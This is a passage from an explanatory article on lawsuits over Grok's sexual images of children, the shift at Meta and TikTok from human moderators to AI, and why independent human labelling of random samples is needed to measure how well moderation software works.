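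New Mexico has since sued Musk personally as well as the companies, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports a separate case in which people allege that tools from Musk's company and Stability AI, another developer, were used to make sexual images of them as children. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* summarises another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images it produces. If that were true, the mistake would be far harder to correct than a bad bank entry, because each new version would be trained on abusive images from the previous one.

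### Who checks the software when reviewers leave?

The measures missing at X need people to run them, but Meta and TikTok are relying less on human reviewers. Meta is phasing in AI systems once they outperform the existing process in its own tests. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that in August 2025 TikTok planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company says software already makes more than 97% of its removals.

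The companies have a reasonable case for automating moderation. No workforce could watch everything people upload, and Meta credits its AI models with a fall in nudity on its platforms. Software also spares people from looking at images that may harm them.

Moderators reply that people catch what the software misses. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated TikTok for three years, told Elton that human reviewers protect the public from what gets past the algorithm, including terrorism and child sexual exploitation. A former Meta trainer also considers human reviewers essential (Burne, 2026, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*). These witnesses know the work, but they have lost or left jobs in the industry, and their accounts can't show how the newest systems compare with people.

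TikTok's 97% doesn't settle the question either. According to allAfrica, software made 97.4% of the 188.3 million removals in three months. The other 4.9 million or so may well include the hardest cases, and the percentage doesn't show how many harmful videos stayed up.

Measurement is the more serious difficulty. Suppose 200 of 100,000 posts are harmful and an AI system removes 160, leaving 40. If the same system then labels a sample of the remaining posts, it will probably miss most of the harmful ones again, and the measured prevalence will be close to zero when the real figure is 0.04%. A platform that replaces its reviewers with software and then uses similar software to measure the result could report a larger improvement than it achieved.

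People therefore need to label at least the random samples, without seeing how the software classified them. This takes far fewer people than moderation. Checking 28,750 images at 30 seconds each takes about 240 hours, or one and a half people working full time for a month. Doing this every month for each of fifty languages would take about 75 people, or 150 if two people labelled each image. Meta and TikTok could easily afford this even after cutting most of their reviewers, and so could a large AI developer. The labellers would need some protection from pressure to report good numbers. They could, for instance, work for a team that doesn't build the filters.

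Outside checks also have gaps. The Oversight Board hears from people who lost an appeal, so it rarely learns about harmful posts that stayed up unless somebody reported them. Regulators can demand more. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) listed training and resources for human reviewers among the steps Meta could take against scam adverts. Meta can still contest the finding. X now sends Ofcom quarterly reports on how quickly it reviews suspected hate and terrorist content. It met its targets in the first report, but the figures come from the company, and fast reviews can still be wrong.

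Independent researchers gave the clearest early account of what Grok was doing, because they could collect its images from X. They could lose that access. X sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier data collection, and although a court dismissed the case, an appeal was pending in January. Outsiders can't collect private chatbot conversations in the same way. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, but these were not a random sample of all private use. Outsiders could estimate a vision-language model's failure rate only if the developer let an auditor draw a random sample under strict privacy rules and label it without the company's help.
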